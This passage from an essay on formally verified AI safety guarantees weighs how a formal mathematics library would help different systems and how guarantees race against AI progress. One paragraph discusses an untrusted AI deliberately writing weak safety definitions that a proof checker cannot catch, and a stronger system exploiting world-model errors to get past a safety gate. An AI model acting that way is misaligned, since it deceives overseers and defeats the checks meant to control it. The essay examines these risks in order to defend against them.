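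Goldhaber and Omohundro would have to concede that skilled AI theorem provers arrived roughly on time but have not led to verified machines. They would also have to allow time for people to check AI-written definitions, since this checking matters most in a safety specification.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems, and a finished library would help some of these much more than others.

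| System | What the applied library would supply | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Very little | Models of the code and the attacker |
| Heated tank or battery | Most of the theorems | Measured bounds and a runtime monitor |
| Power grid with a neural controller | Theorems about stability and noise | An up-to-date grid model and a certificate for the controller |
| Biology lab | Little that bears on the main difficulty | A definition of harm and models of living things |

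If someone finished a faithful library in 2027, verified controllers for simple, well-measured machines could plausibly follow within months. Controllers for power grids would probably take years longer, because grid models are large and keep changing. The library gives little reason to expect guarantees for biology labs any sooner.

### Two clocks

The AI systems that could fill the library are also among those that need guarantees. As they improve, formalization gets faster, but people also need the results sooner.

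If the work needed to guarantee the newest AI systems and the speed of doing that work both double every six months, the time needed for a guarantee stays the same. If that time is one year, guarantees will always cover last year's systems, while the newest ones will require four times as much work. This would be acceptable only if developers waited a year before deploying each new system, and ARIA no longer counts on an international agreement on such delays.

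Assuming equal speed is too pessimistic for the library itself, because the standard textbooks don't get longer as AI improves. Once agents have formalized them, only upkeep and occasional additions remain. The assumption may be too optimistic for the rest of the work. The seL4 studies suggested that proof effort grows with the square of a specification's size. If specifications doubled in size every six months, proving would have to become four times as fast in the same period to keep up. Measuring a plant or agreeing on an acceptable risk may hardly speed up.

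A gate like the tank's is partly protected from this race. Its proof doesn't depend on how capable the AI system is, so a stronger system doesn't require a longer proof. But a stronger system may be better at finding situations that the world model gets wrong. If that raised the chance of a model error from one in a thousand to one in a hundred per minute, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for an hour, under the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, would fall from 94 to 55 per cent, even though every theorem in the library would still be correct.

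AI systems also get harder to trust as they improve. A kernel can check a proof from an untrusted AI system, but it can't detect whether the system has deliberately written a weak definition. Ammann notes that the benefit from AI depends on how well aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. This is a reason to have people check the library's main definitions soon, even if some proofs have to wait.

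Work on the library could even bring the deadline closer by speeding up AI progress. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use the programme's open-source tools to train their next models, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. The original thesis called for strict secrecy in the machine-learning stage, partly because its results could help people misuse AI. An applied library would probably add little to frontier AI progress, since companies already have plenty of other mathematics and code to train on. But the effect would be larger if training on proofs about physical systems also made models better at designing and controlling such systems.
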